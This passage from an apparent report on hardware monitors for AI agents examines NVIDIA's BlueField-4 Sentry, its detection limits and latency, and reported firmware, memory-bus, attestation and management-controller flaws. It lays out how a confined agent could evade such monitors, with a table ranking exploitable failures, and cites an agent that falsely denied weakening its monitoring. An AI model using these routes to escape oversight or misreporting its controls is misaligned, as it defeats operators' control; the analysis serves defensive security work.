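Argus also builds profiles of normal behavior. NVIDIA reasons that containers started from the same image should behave consistently, so a deviation may indicate an attack. This suits a web service that does the same job all day, but it works poorly for AI agents. NVIDIA notes in its post on OpenShell that agents choose their steps as they work, and may download code or build new tools. Argus also treats the execution of a bash shell as suspicious, but bash is the main tool of many coding agents, so an operator would have to relax that check or accept constant alerts.

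### DOCA Vault checks the file

The agent has to open the customer records before it can upload them. In NVIDIA's design, the DPU presents network storage to the host as if it were a local drive. The host's ordinary storage driver sends its requests over PCIe to the DPU, where DOCA Vault intercepts them.

Vault combines each request with information from Argus about the process that made it. It then checks the process, the file and the action (such as open, read or write) against a policy, and can block the request before any data moves. NVIDIA says policies can also restrict which programs may run and prevent the creation of unauthorized files.

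For the storage it controls, Vault comes fairly close to Anderson's reference monitor, since the host has to go through it to reach a file. It has three gaps that matter for agents:

- Vault handles file storage. Many cloud services store data as objects that programs fetch with web requests, and checking those requests would be a job for Tower.
- Like any monitor on the storage path, Vault can miss reads of a file that is already in the host's memory.
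- Vault relies on Argus to identify the process, so false kernel data can mislead it too.

If the complaints are in the same file as the rest of the customer records, Vault has to let the agent open that file. Blocking the upload is then the last chance to stop the theft. Schneider's rule against sending anything after reading a certain file would work here, and the DPU is a good place to enforce it because both the file request and the upload pass through it. NVIDIA says its components share telemetry and policy context, which such a rule would require.

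### Quarantine

Tower and Vault can each refuse a single request. Sentry can also quarantine the agent, which NVIDIA says takes milliseconds. DOCA Flow, a library for programming the DPU's packet-processing circuits, is a suitable tool for this. It can turn the DPU into a firewall that tracks and blocks connections. This works on encrypted traffic too, because the firewall uses addresses and port numbers and doesn't read the contents.

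Cutting the network would separate the agent from its model and from the stranger's server, but it would not by itself stop programs already running on the host. A script the agent had started could keep deleting local files, and an agent running a small model on the host might not need the connection at all. NVIDIA says the BlueField-4 keeps tamper-evident records for investigators, so the script should not be able to erase those.

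### What "in-silicon" means

NVIDIA describes Sentry as "in-silicon" security, meaning that the security software runs on the DPU's processors and packet circuits instead of the host's. The software inspects network requests, file requests and selected structures in memory. NVIDIA does not describe Argus, Vault or Flow as keeping a full record of bus transactions or tracing CPU instructions.

Sentry therefore has more in common with a network proxy, a file gateway and BlueGuard than with Vigilare, which captured every write to protected memory, or Kargos, which checked the processor's branches. This affects what it can detect:

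| Event on the agent's server | Component that could detect it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt to the model, or the reply | Tower | No other route to a model exists |
| The agent opens a file | Vault | The DPU presents the storage |
| A new process starts | Argus | The process appears in the kernel data that Argus reads |
| Something alters kernel memory and then restores it | Argus, at best | Argus reads that memory before the restoration |
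| A program jumps to injected code | No component records the jump | Argus may find evidence of the code afterwards |
| Two programs signal through a shared cache | None | – |

Whether the DPU is on the only network path depends on the machine. WWT, which installs NVIDIA's systems, lists one BlueField-4 and four ConnectX-9 SuperNICs (network adapters for AI traffic) in each GPU server of a Vera Rubin rack. Argus can still recover some information about traffic on InfiniBand, a network type common in AI clusters, but it gets this from the host's kernel memory. NVIDIA says customers who rent such a server can move data through the SuperNICs but cannot control their management functions, which stay on the DPU.

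An agent confined to a Vera server might have no access to these adapters. An operator who ran an agent's tools on a GPU server instead would have to make sure that the agent could not use the SuperNICs to bypass Tower.

### "Within milliseconds"

NVIDIA does not always count Sentry's response time from the same event. In *Nvidia launches OpenShell reference architecture for safe agents*, which follows the company's announcement closely, Gibson (2026) writes that Sentry stops an agent in milliseconds if it attempts to leave its software boundary. The summary of NVIDIA's OpenShell post refers to quarantine within milliseconds when Sentry detects a violation. Under the second wording, the figure would exclude the time needed to detect the violation, which could be much longer.

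Even a few milliseconds may be too long. If a quarantine takes 5 milliseconds from the start of an upload, the agent can send a good deal of data first:

| Speed of the connection | Data sent in 5 ms | Time to send 2 MiB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gb/s | 0.6 MB | 16.8 ms |
| 10 Gb/s | 6.3 MB | 1.7 ms |
| 100 Gb/s | 62.5 MB | 0.17 ms |
| 800 Gb/s | 500 MB | 0.02 ms |

At 10 gigabits per second or more, all the customer records would be sent out before the quarantine took effect. Stopping a small theft therefore depends on the inline checks in Tower and Vault, which hold the request until they allow or block it. Quarantine is more useful for limiting what the agent does next.

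### "Up to 1,000x faster"

This figure compares Argus with other "agentless" tools. An agent here is monitoring software that an administrator installs on the host, so an agentless tool monitors a machine without installing anything on it. NVIDIA's account of DOCA security compares its product with "software-only agentless approaches", and GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils security tech for Vera Bluefield-4 STX* reports a similar comparison with existing agentless runtime products. The figure therefore does not compare Argus with ordinary security software on the host, which can react to a system call as it happens.

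NVIDIA names no competing product and gives no times in seconds, so it is hard to tell from the thousandfold improvement it reports how fast Argus is. Argus would need about 86 seconds to notice a change if the slower tool took a day, but only 10 milliseconds if the slower tool took 10 seconds. BlueGuard's reported speedup over earlier work was only 4.3 times.

The figure also predates the current hardware. NVIDIA used it when it introduced Argus, which it said had no effect on system performance. It now makes the same claim for BlueField-4, although it says that BlueField-4 has six times the computing power of BlueField-3. The figure therefore looks more like a repeated marketing claim than a new measurement.

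### 800 gigabits per second

NVIDIA says that DOCA enforces network and file access policies at up to 800 Gb/s. CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals BlueField-4 DPU, packed with 64-Core Grace CPU* gives the same figure for the card's network throughput. Packet circuits that apply simple rules, such as a list of permitted addresses, could plausibly process traffic at that speed.

Tower's work is much harder because it has to decrypt each request and interpret it. Suppose the DPU's 64 processor cores ran at 3 gigahertz and handled the whole 800 Gb/s, or 100 GB per second:

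64 × 3 billion cycles per second ÷ 100 billion bytes per second = 1.92 cycles per byte

Two clock cycles per byte would leave almost no time to evaluate a policy, let alone run an AI model on the text. Dedicated circuits can do some of the work. Tetrate, which makes its own version of Envoy, tested the proxy on the older BlueField-3 and reports that throughput doubled when the card's network hardware took over the encryption. NVIDIA's 800 Gb/s figure is not a measure of how fast Sentry can analyze the meaning of what an agent is sending.

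The load is probably manageable for the agent's conversation with its model, which is mostly text. It could become a problem if agents copied large datasets through Tower.

### Up to 20% more agents

Gibson also repeats NVIDIA's claim that Sentry on BlueField-4 increases a server's agent capacity by up to 20%. NVIDIA usually argues that a DPU takes security work off the host's processor. If that work had taken up a sixth of the processor, removing it would give agents the whole processor instead of five-sixths, a 20% increase. A server with lighter security software would gain less, and one without any would gain nothing.

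At the prices assumed earlier, a DPU must free more than a tenth of a server's capacity to pay for itself, so a real gain of 20% would cover its cost. That would be a good commercial reason to buy Sentry, but it would not show that Sentry catches misbehaving agents.

### Missing detection figures

None of these numbers measures accuracy. NVIDIA's account of DOCA security gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, and there appears to be no published independent test of Sentry as of early December 2026.

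False positives could matter more here than in ordinary malware detection because Sentry can act on its own detections. NVIDIA's post on OpenShell, which credits the cloud company CoreWeave with measurements of agent workloads on Vera processors, says one rack can support more than 11,000 agent environments at once. Suppose each environment sends ten requests a minute and an AI classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. Sentry would then raise about 110 false alarms a minute on one rack. If each led to a quarantine, the operator could lose more work to mistaken quarantines than to harmful agents.

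Fixed rules, such as a list of permitted destinations, avoid this kind of random error, but they catch only violations that somebody anticipated. An operator could use only fixed rules to block requests and use the classifier to trigger closer inspection, as Aboelmagd and colleagues do with counters.

### Availability and customers

OpenShell and Sentry, the two halves of the platform, are at different stages of release. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that OpenShell is broadly available as open-source software and that NVIDIA says it can be extended to Arm and Intel processors. Sentry is an optional layer that needs a BlueField-4 card. When NVIDIA announced the card, it expected early availability in 2026 as part of its Vera Rubin systems.

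Many operators could therefore adopt OpenShell without having the hardware for Sentry.

Mascellino reports that more than 100 organizations are working with the platform, including Anthropic, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and SAP, but "working with" could mean anything from an early trial to full deployment. On December 1, NVIDIA named CrowdStrike, Databricks, IBM, Palantir, ServiceNow and others as companies that had adopted OpenShell, though adopting OpenShell does not imply using Sentry.

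In November, NVIDIA presented BlueField-4 and DOCA as protection for large agent data centers under the name Scale-In, as Albertson (2026) reported in *AI networking adds security*. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, summarized the full design by saying that agents can "think on Rubin, act on Vera and be governed on BlueField". All three are NVIDIA products, so a customer who follows this design depends on one company for the model's hardware, the agent's hardware and the monitor.

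### Processor telemetry in PCs

PC makers have sold hardware-assisted threat detection for longer, mostly to catch malware. Intel Threat Detection Technology uses machine learning on processor telemetry to recognize malicious programs. It continually monitors every process, including those of legitimate applications, because attackers have hidden malware in trusted software, according to an undated note from the market analysis firm ABI Research. Some of the analysis runs on the PC's integrated graphics processor to reduce the load on the CPU, and the detection models can update themselves after deployment.

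ABI Research calls the technology mature, well-tested and effective, but its note gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The firm thinks the technology is most useful for passing results to other security software, which can combine them with further evidence. The counter-based detectors that Zhou and colleagues tested flagged many harmless programs, so this is a sensible way to use a weak signal.

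Like other processor telemetry, it probably wouldn't help much with the customer records, but it might help if the agent ran recognizable malware on an employee's PC.

Intel and Dell presented newer work in August 2026 that addresses data leaks more directly. Villamil (2026), in *On-device AI security moves below the OS in AI PCs*, reports that the security company CrowdStrike had put an AI model for data protection on a Dell PC. The model runs on Intel's neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip designed for AI calculations, and classifies data on the device so that sensitive material does not have to go to the cloud for inspection. The main concern is employees pasting confidential information into chatbots.

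Here too, "in silicon" means that the software runs on the chip, in this case the NPU. The classifier examines the data itself, not a record of chip activity. It could recognize customer records by their contents and might catch an agent on the PC that tried to send them unencrypted. Intel and Dell did not present it as a defense against an agent that attacks the operating system.

Dell also lets security staff check whether a PC's BIOS is intact and alerts them if something tampers with it. The BIOS is the main firmware, the low-level software that starts the PC before the operating system loads. This would matter if an agent tried to hide in the firmware to survive a reinstallation of the operating system. The evidence is mainly statements by an Intel director and a Dell director at a CrowdStrike event, and the outlet that reported them disclosed that it was a paid media partner for the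 event.

| Product | What it examines | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Sentry | Network requests, file requests and selected kernel memory | AI agents and intruders in data centers |
| Intel Threat Detection Technology | Processor telemetry | Malware |
| CrowdStrike's model on the Intel NPU | The contents of data on the PC | Data leaks, especially into AI tools |
| Dell's firmware warnings | The state of the BIOS and other firmware | Attacks beneath the operating system |

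### What a large deployment would prove

If thousands of companies ran Sentry for a year, they could learn how much it slows agents, how often it interrupts legitimate work, whether Argus keeps working after kernel updates, and how many people they need to handle its alerts. Sentry would probably also stop some accidents, such as an agent connecting to an unapproved server because of a bad instruction.

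A year without a reported escape would be weak evidence that Sentry can stop a capable agent. Perhaps no agent tried to get past it, or one succeeded and the records looked normal. Even a million ordinary tasks would not test Sentry against an agent that has taken over the host's kernel if no agent did so during those tasks.

A deliberate test would be much more informative. Testers could give a strong agent full control of a host behind Sentry, plant a marked file in the host's storage, and instruct the agent to get the file out by any means. They would also need matching tasks in which the agent has permission to send a similar file, since a monitor that blocks everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If the agent failed in all 300 independent attempts, the testers could conclude with 95% confidence that its success rate under those conditions was below about 1%. A more capable agent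 would need a new test.

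## Reported failures of the hardware that monitors rely on

Testing a monitor against a strong agent would also test the chips and firmware beneath the monitor, and security researchers have already found many flaws at that level. A hardware monitor relies on six assumptions:

- Every path the agent could use goes through the monitor.
- The host cannot alter the monitor or anything the monitor relies on.
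- The firmware is authentic, meaning that the manufacturer wrote it and nobody has changed it.
- The chip matches its design.
- The keys that sign attestations are secret.
- Nobody has deceived or compromised the people who run the monitor.

At least one reported case bears on each assumption, although the evidence on the fourth is thin. Nearly all the cases come from security research, not from attacks by AI agents. The access an attacker needs ranges from a network connection to physical access to the hardware.

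### Firmware that falsely reported DMA protection

The IOMMU can confine a device only if the machine's startup firmware sets it up. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (2025) describes motherboards whose firmware reported to the operator that DMA protection was active although it had not initialized the IOMMU correctly. A malicious PCIe device could then read or change memory before the operating system's defenses loaded. The first assumption failed because the device's requests bypassed the check.

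Nick Peterson and Mohamed Al-Sharifi of the game company Riot Games found the flaw. An attacker needs physical access to install the device. CERT/CC, a US center that coordinates reports of security flaws, lists ASRock, ASUS, GIGABYTE and MSI as affected. The public register of flaws lists the ASUS case as CVE-2025-11901. These manufacturers have begun to release firmware updates, and ASUS also tells its users to select full DMA protection in the settings. The server maker Supermicro reported that its firmware was not affected, but the status of Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Amazon and Google was unknown.

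An operator who depends on the IOMMU should therefore test it, for example with a device that attempts a forbidden read, instead of trusting the status the firmware displays.

Some machines run with the IOMMU off, which avoids the loss of network speed described earlier. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, reports that two research teams independently used errors in GPU memory to take control of the host's main memory. The attacks worked on two NVIDIA cards from the Ampere generation. They run as software, without physical access to the machine. They need the IOMMU to be off, which is the default BIOS setting, so the remedy is to turn it on.

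In 2019, a research project called Thunderclap showed that malicious devices could access data even on computers with an active IOMMU, because operating systems let devices reach more memory than they needed.

### Memory that access checks did not protect

Most access checks examine a physical address, which the memory controller then converts into a location on the memory chips. In August 2026, the security researcher Christopher Domas showed that software could alter this conversion on some older AMD processors. A request could then pass the usual checks and still reach memory reserved for firmware or for AMD's security processor.

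InfoQ's *DRAM Controller Register Manipulation Breaks CPU Memory Isolation* (2026) says that changing the DRAM controller's settings lets "unprivileged software" into protected memory, but it also explains that the attacker needs kernel privileges to change them. AMD's *Memory Aliasing Vulnerability* (2026) likewise says that the attacker must already have administrator privileges. AMD no longer issues security updates for the affected Family 15h and 16h chips, so it has not fixed them.

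Few operators would run agents on processors that old, but the finding matters for monitor design. Vigilare's circuit, for example, recognized forbidden writes by their addresses before the writes reached the memory controller. If the host could change which memory locations those addresses referred to, such a circuit would presumably miss a write to the kernel that used a harmless-looking address.

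Newer designs can prevent this by locking the settings at startup. *Terracotta* (2026) proposes a programmable memory controller that accepts only settings that the system's designer has signed, and locks them until the next restart. An operating system that an agent has taken over could not change them. The scheme assumes that the system's designer and the memory manufacturer are trustworthy.

Researchers at the universities of Birmingham and Durham presented a related failure in the same month. According to the University of Birmingham's *Attackers can bypass Microsoft's flagship Windows security defences without physical access* (2026), some memory modules let software alter the module's description of itself, which made it possible to bypass the access controls in Windows 11. The researchers could read and change any memory on the machine. They also disabled antivirus programs and the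 monitoring software that companies install on employees' PCs.

Windows is supposed to protect this memory even from an administrator. Earlier attacks of this kind needed physical access, but this one needs only a script. Microsoft issued mitigations in April 2026, and PCs with Secure Boot turned on are safe from the attack in its current form. The memory maker Corsair has released a tool that protects its modules against such changes. The survey covered consumer modules, so its results apply more directly to agents on PCs than to agents in data centers.

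### Management controllers that attackers can reach

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small computer inside a server, with its own firmware, operating system and network address. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) notes that nearly every business server has one. Administrators use it to restart, reconfigure or update the server remotely, even when the server is off.

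Like a DPU, a BMC does not depend on the host's operating system, but attackers may still be able to attack it over the network.

In 2023, the security company Eclypsium reported two flaws in MegaRAC, AMI's BMC firmware. An attacker could combine them to run code on a BMC without logging in, according to Version 2's *How to find MegaRAC BMCs* (2023). Products from AMD, Dell, HPE, Lenovo, NVIDIA and others used this firmware.

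NVIDIA's offensive security team has also tested the firmware of baseboard management controllers. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws and nine working exploits, and warns that a compromised controller can give an attacker lasting, hidden access to a whole fleet of machines.

In August 2026, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* (2026) reported further flaws in controllers from several manufacturers, including Dell, HPE and Supermicro. TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* puts the number at more than a dozen. The researchers' scans found 86,000 controllers on the public internet and 120,000 more on internal networks. runZero is withholding the technical details until manufacturers have time to respond. It advises operators to install updates as they appear and keep the controllers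 on a separate, restricted network.

An older flaw is in the specification for these controllers, so it affects products from many companies. The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of the 36,872 controllers scanned on the internet gave out data derived from a password to anyone who asked, without requiring a login. The register of flaws has listed it since 2013.

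These cases suggest a risk for DPUs, though they are not direct evidence of flaws in them. A DPU also has firmware and an administrative login. If an agent's server can reach that login over the network, the agent can try to break in without first getting past the PCIe boundary between the host and the card.

### A model that changes after the check

A monitor may also rely on something that passed its checks and then changed. In October 2026, Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated this with AI models. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that compromising the underlying machine could affect a model's reasoning without ordinary security tools detecting it. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that this kind of compromise could make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers.

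International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's explanation that a component with enough privilege can alter a model in memory, even after the operator has verified and loaded its files. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, lists several such components, including firmware, memory controllers and management processors, and calls the host the easiest target. An agent with administrator powers on the machine that runs a model might therefore be able to change that model. Operators have to limit who can write to the model's memory and keep checking it as it runs, because there is no single bug to fix.

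Eclypsium sells firmware security and NVIDIA sells Sentry, so both benefit from concern about this problem. But the problem follows from a known limit of attestation, since a hash taken at startup does not reflect later changes. NVIDIA says that attestation of a protected GPU workload typically happens once, at startup.

*How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* (University of Toronto) describes an attack that changes single bits in the memory of an NVIDIA graphics card. The attack matters for monitors that use AI classifiers, as Sentry can, because changing one bit could reduce a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% (Osborne, 2026, *AI's hidden attack surface*). An operator would probably notice a drop that large, but a more careful change that made the classifier miss only one kind of upload would be harder to detect.

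### False microcode and counterfeit chips

Microcode is low-level code inside a processor that defines how it carries out some of its instructions. AMD's processors are supposed to accept a microcode update only if AMD has signed it. Google researchers Josh Eads, Kristoffer Janke, Eduardo Vela, Tavis Ormandy and Matteo Rizzo found that the signature check was faulty and reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024.

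AMD said that an attacker with local administrator privilege could use a flaw, CVE-2024-56161, to load malicious microcode and compromise a protected virtual machine (The Hacker News, 2025). The flaw broke the assumption that firmware is authentic, and exploiting it requires no physical access. Openwall (2025), a security mailing list, traces the flaw to the algorithm AMD used to verify signatures.

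AMD and Google announced the flaw together in February 2025. TechTarget's *AMD, Google disclose Zen processor microcode vulnerability* reports that the flaw had leaked in January, when an ASUS update page mentioned a patch. The patch may not fully fix the problem, because attackers can sometimes return a processor to older, vulnerable microcode, according to the firmware security company Binarly (2025).

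False microcode could in principle undermine any record the same processor makes, including its counters and instruction traces. It would not change the software on a DPU, but the DPU would still have to interpret whatever the altered host wrote to memory.

The assumption that a chip matches its design is harder to test. Osborne reports that counterfeit chips have entered global distribution channels, so buyers can't always be sure what they have bought. The counterfeits are much weaker evidence that someone has built a hidden bypass into a monitoring chip. Attestation would probably not expose such a chip, because it measures software, and an altered chip could run the correct software and sign the correct hash. An agent confined to software could not alter a finished chip's circuits, but it might benefit from a weakness somebody else built in.

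### Attestation keys and devices on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks on trusted execution environments. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| Study | Researchers | Hardware | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue University | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Up to $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Less than €50 |
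| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik | Intel and AMD servers with newer DDR5 memory | Less than $1,000 |

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for an attack like theirs at about $170,000. They built theirs from secondhand parts with tweezers and simple soldering irons. The attack requires control of the host's kernel as well as physical access.

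Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully trusted and up to date. The key let them sign false statements about what software a machine was running. They also ran GPU workloads without any hardware protection and passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting an attestation from a different computer. A company that used attestation to check a remote monitor could therefore receive a valid signature even if the monitor was not running.

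The chipmakers have not fixed the problem and do not consider it their responsibility. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no plans for mitigations, for the same reason. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) says that confidential computing has always excluded physical attacks from its threat models. Airlock's designers also exclude them. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption in current processors. Some customers now check that a processor is in a known data center, or accept only processors from an approved list.

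An attacker can also forge attestations without physical access to the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes a software-only attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. A malicious cloud host could use it to read and change the memory of a protected virtual machine and to forge its attestation reports. Fabricked exploits a weakness in how AMD's server processors route memory requests during startup. To use the attack, an agent inside an ordinary virtual machine would first have to take over the host, including its startup process.

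### Operators and maintenance staff

An agent that cannot touch a server might persuade, pay or trick someone who can. KU Leuven names data center maintenance staff as one possible route for Battering RAM and says the attack leaves no trace. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that TEE.fail takes about three minutes. An accomplice would not need long with the machine, but someone would still have to build the device and get it into the building.

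The people who control the keys are another weak point. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says its design for protecting models does not cover physical attacks or a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service. Requiring a vote to relax isolation, as Guillotine does, is one way to limit the damage a single person can do.

Honest operators can also be wrong about the state of the machine. An error in the motherboard firmware gave them false information about DMA protection. The OpenAI agent's false denial that it had weakened the company's monitoring is direct evidence that operators cannot rely on an agent's own account of the controls around it, although the agent did not defeat any hardware.

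### Which failures an agent could exploit from software

The cases fall into a rough order, starting with those that need the least access:

| What the agent would need first | Failures it might then exploit | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| A network route to a management controller | Flaws in the controller's firmware or login | A separate management network; updates |
| The ability to run its own code on a GPU | Memory errors on the affected Ampere cards | An active IOMMU |
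| Administrator or kernel privileges | AMD's microcode check; memory settings on old AMD chips; unprotected memory modules; changes to a running model | Updates, newer hardware and Secure Boot |
| Control of the host beneath a protected virtual machine | Fabricked | Keeping the agent from taking over the host |
| A person with access to the machine | The IOMMU startup flaw; WireTap; Battering RAM; TEE.fail | Physical security; checks on where the processor is |
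| Influence over a chip's manufacture or supply | Counterfeit or altered chips | Inspection and control of the supply chain |

In CERT/CC's description of the startup flaw, the attack uses a device that someone installs. An agent might be able to exploit the same flaw at the next restart without a person's help, if it had already altered the firmware of a card in the machine.

A hardware monitor is meant to keep working after an agent has taken over the kernel, so the most relevant flaws are those that need administrator powers, along with those an agent can reach over a network. Manufacturers, however, often treat a flaw as less serious if it needs administrator powers. AMD, for example, says that this requirement significantly limits the likely effect of Domas's finding on customers. That is reasonable for an ordinary PC, where an intruder with those powers can already do most kinds of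 damage.

Agents may also find flaws that nobody has reported. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) states that new AI capabilities have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. Defenders can use the same capabilities to find and fix flaws first, but firmware on thousands of servers takes time to update, and some hardware flaws have no update.

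### The case for buying everything from one vendor

NVIDIA supplies the processor, GPU and DPU in its design for agents, and it can also supply much of the attestation. It describes a service that checks evidence from its GPUs, along with measurements from an AMD or Intel processor, against a list of expected values. In a server with NVIDIA's own Vera processor, even the processor would come from NVIDIA, so there might be no hardware from another company.

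Integration has security advantages. Components from one company can exchange information that separate products might not share, as when Sentry checks a network request against what it has read in the host's memory. A single vendor could also bind the processor, GPU and DPU into one attestation, which would show that they belong to the same machine. After breaking Intel's attestation, Chuang and colleagues passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which suggests that the link between the two companies' evidence was weak.

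Repairs may also be simpler when one company controls the whole design, because it could release one tested set of updates. After the IOMMU startup flaw, customers had to follow separate advisories from different motherboard makers, whose updates arrived at different times. A large vendor can also afford specialists to attack its own products, as NVIDIA did with management controllers.

### The case for independent or open hardware

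The main disadvantage is that one failure can affect every layer. If the host processor, the DPU and the attestation service all accept updates signed by the same company, a stolen signing key or a bad update could compromise the agent's host, the monitor watching it and the evidence that the monitor is sound. There would be no separate record to check the false one against.

The vendor also has a conflict of interest. It decides which attacks its guarantees cover, and it loses sales if customers conclude that its monitor doesn't work. An outside tester with access to the hardware would have less reason to overlook a failure.

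An operator can add a partly independent check cheaply. For example, a network switch from another manufacturer could count the bytes that leave the rack, and the operator could compare its total with the DPU's, just as the operator can use the DPU's total to check the host's logs. An agent would then have to compromise the switch as well to hide a transfer completely.

Hardware from different brands can still share the same flaws. Many competing companies used MegaRAC in their products, and the password flaw came from a specification that all their controllers followed. An operator would need to know who supplied the firmware, network code and security chips in each product, and manufacturers do not always disclose this.

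Open hardware lets outsiders inspect a design, and open firmware lets an operator compile a copy and compare it with what is on the device. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor be small enough for complete analysis is easier to meet when anyone can do the analysis. But openness does not ensure that people find the flaws. runZero's list of vulnerable controllers includes the open-source OpenBMC along with several proprietary products. A published design also does not prove that a factory built the chip to match, and if many manufacturers adopt the same open code, they will share its bugs.

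A small open monitor from a different supplier might therefore work best alongside an integrated system. The integrated system would observe more, while the simpler monitor would check a few important facts, such as how much data left the machine.

### Why an imperfect second boundary can still help

A critic could argue that, given these failures, a hardware monitor just gives operators false confidence. Defenders reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. An agent that escapes its sandbox and takes over the kernel still has to defeat the monitor, and a trick that worked on Linux may not work against a DPU. The agent may also need several attempts, and each could raise an alarm. Engineers call this layering of protections defense in depth, and Bengio and colleagues organize their research priorities for AI safety around the same idea.

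The argument depends on how the failures are related. Let *A* be the event that the agent breaks through the software boundary, and *B* the event that the hardware monitor fails to stop it. The probability that both happen is:

*P*(*A* and *B*) = *P*(*A*) × *P*(*B* given *A*)

Suppose, for example, that the software fails against 10% of attacks and the monitor against 20%. If the failures are independent, meaning the monitor is no more likely to fail when the software has failed, both fail in 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of attacks. The monitor therefore reduces the number of successful attacks by 80%.

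Now suppose the two boundaries have a common weakness, such as an administrator's password that opens both, and that the agent finds it in 5% of attacks. To keep the overall failure rates at 10% and 20%, the software must fail for other reasons in about 5.26% of the remaining cases, and the monitor in about 15.79%. If these other failures are independent, then:

*P*(*A* and *B*) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 × 0.1579 = about 0.058

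| Relationship between the failures | Chance that the monitor fails once the software has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 2% |
| Common weakness in 5% of attacks | 58% | 5.8% |
| The monitor fails whenever the software does | 100% | 10% |

The shared weakness nearly triples the number of successful attacks, although neither boundary is less reliable on its own. In the last row, the monitor adds no protection, even though it still stops 80% of attacks when tested alone. An operator who tested each boundary separately would therefore not learn how well they work together.

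In this example, the same calculation shows that separating the passwords would reduce failures much more than buying a better monitor. If the operator bought a monitor that failed against only 10% of attacks but left the common weakness at 5%, both boundaries would still fail in about 5.3% of attacks. Keeping the original monitor and separating the passwords to reduce the common weakness to 1% would lower that figure to about 2.7%.

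A second boundary also limits repeated attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of breaking the software boundary, an agent that tries 50 times has a 99.5% chance of breaking it at least once. But if the operator shuts the agent down the first time the monitor catches a breakout, an independent monitor reduces the agent's chance of success to about 20%. With the common weakness, that chance would be about 58%.

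A capable agent, however, would choose its attacks deliberately. It might wait until it had found a flaw in each boundary, or look first for a weakness they share. Its chance of success could then be much higher than the average over many attacks. The operator could also lose the monitor's benefit by relaxing the sandbox because the monitor is there.

The monitor probably cannot be completely independent of the host, since the two usually share a building, a power supply and some staff. But an operator can remove some of the shared weaknesses without buying new hardware, by giving the monitor its own administrators and passwords and putting its management port on a network that the agent's server cannot reach.
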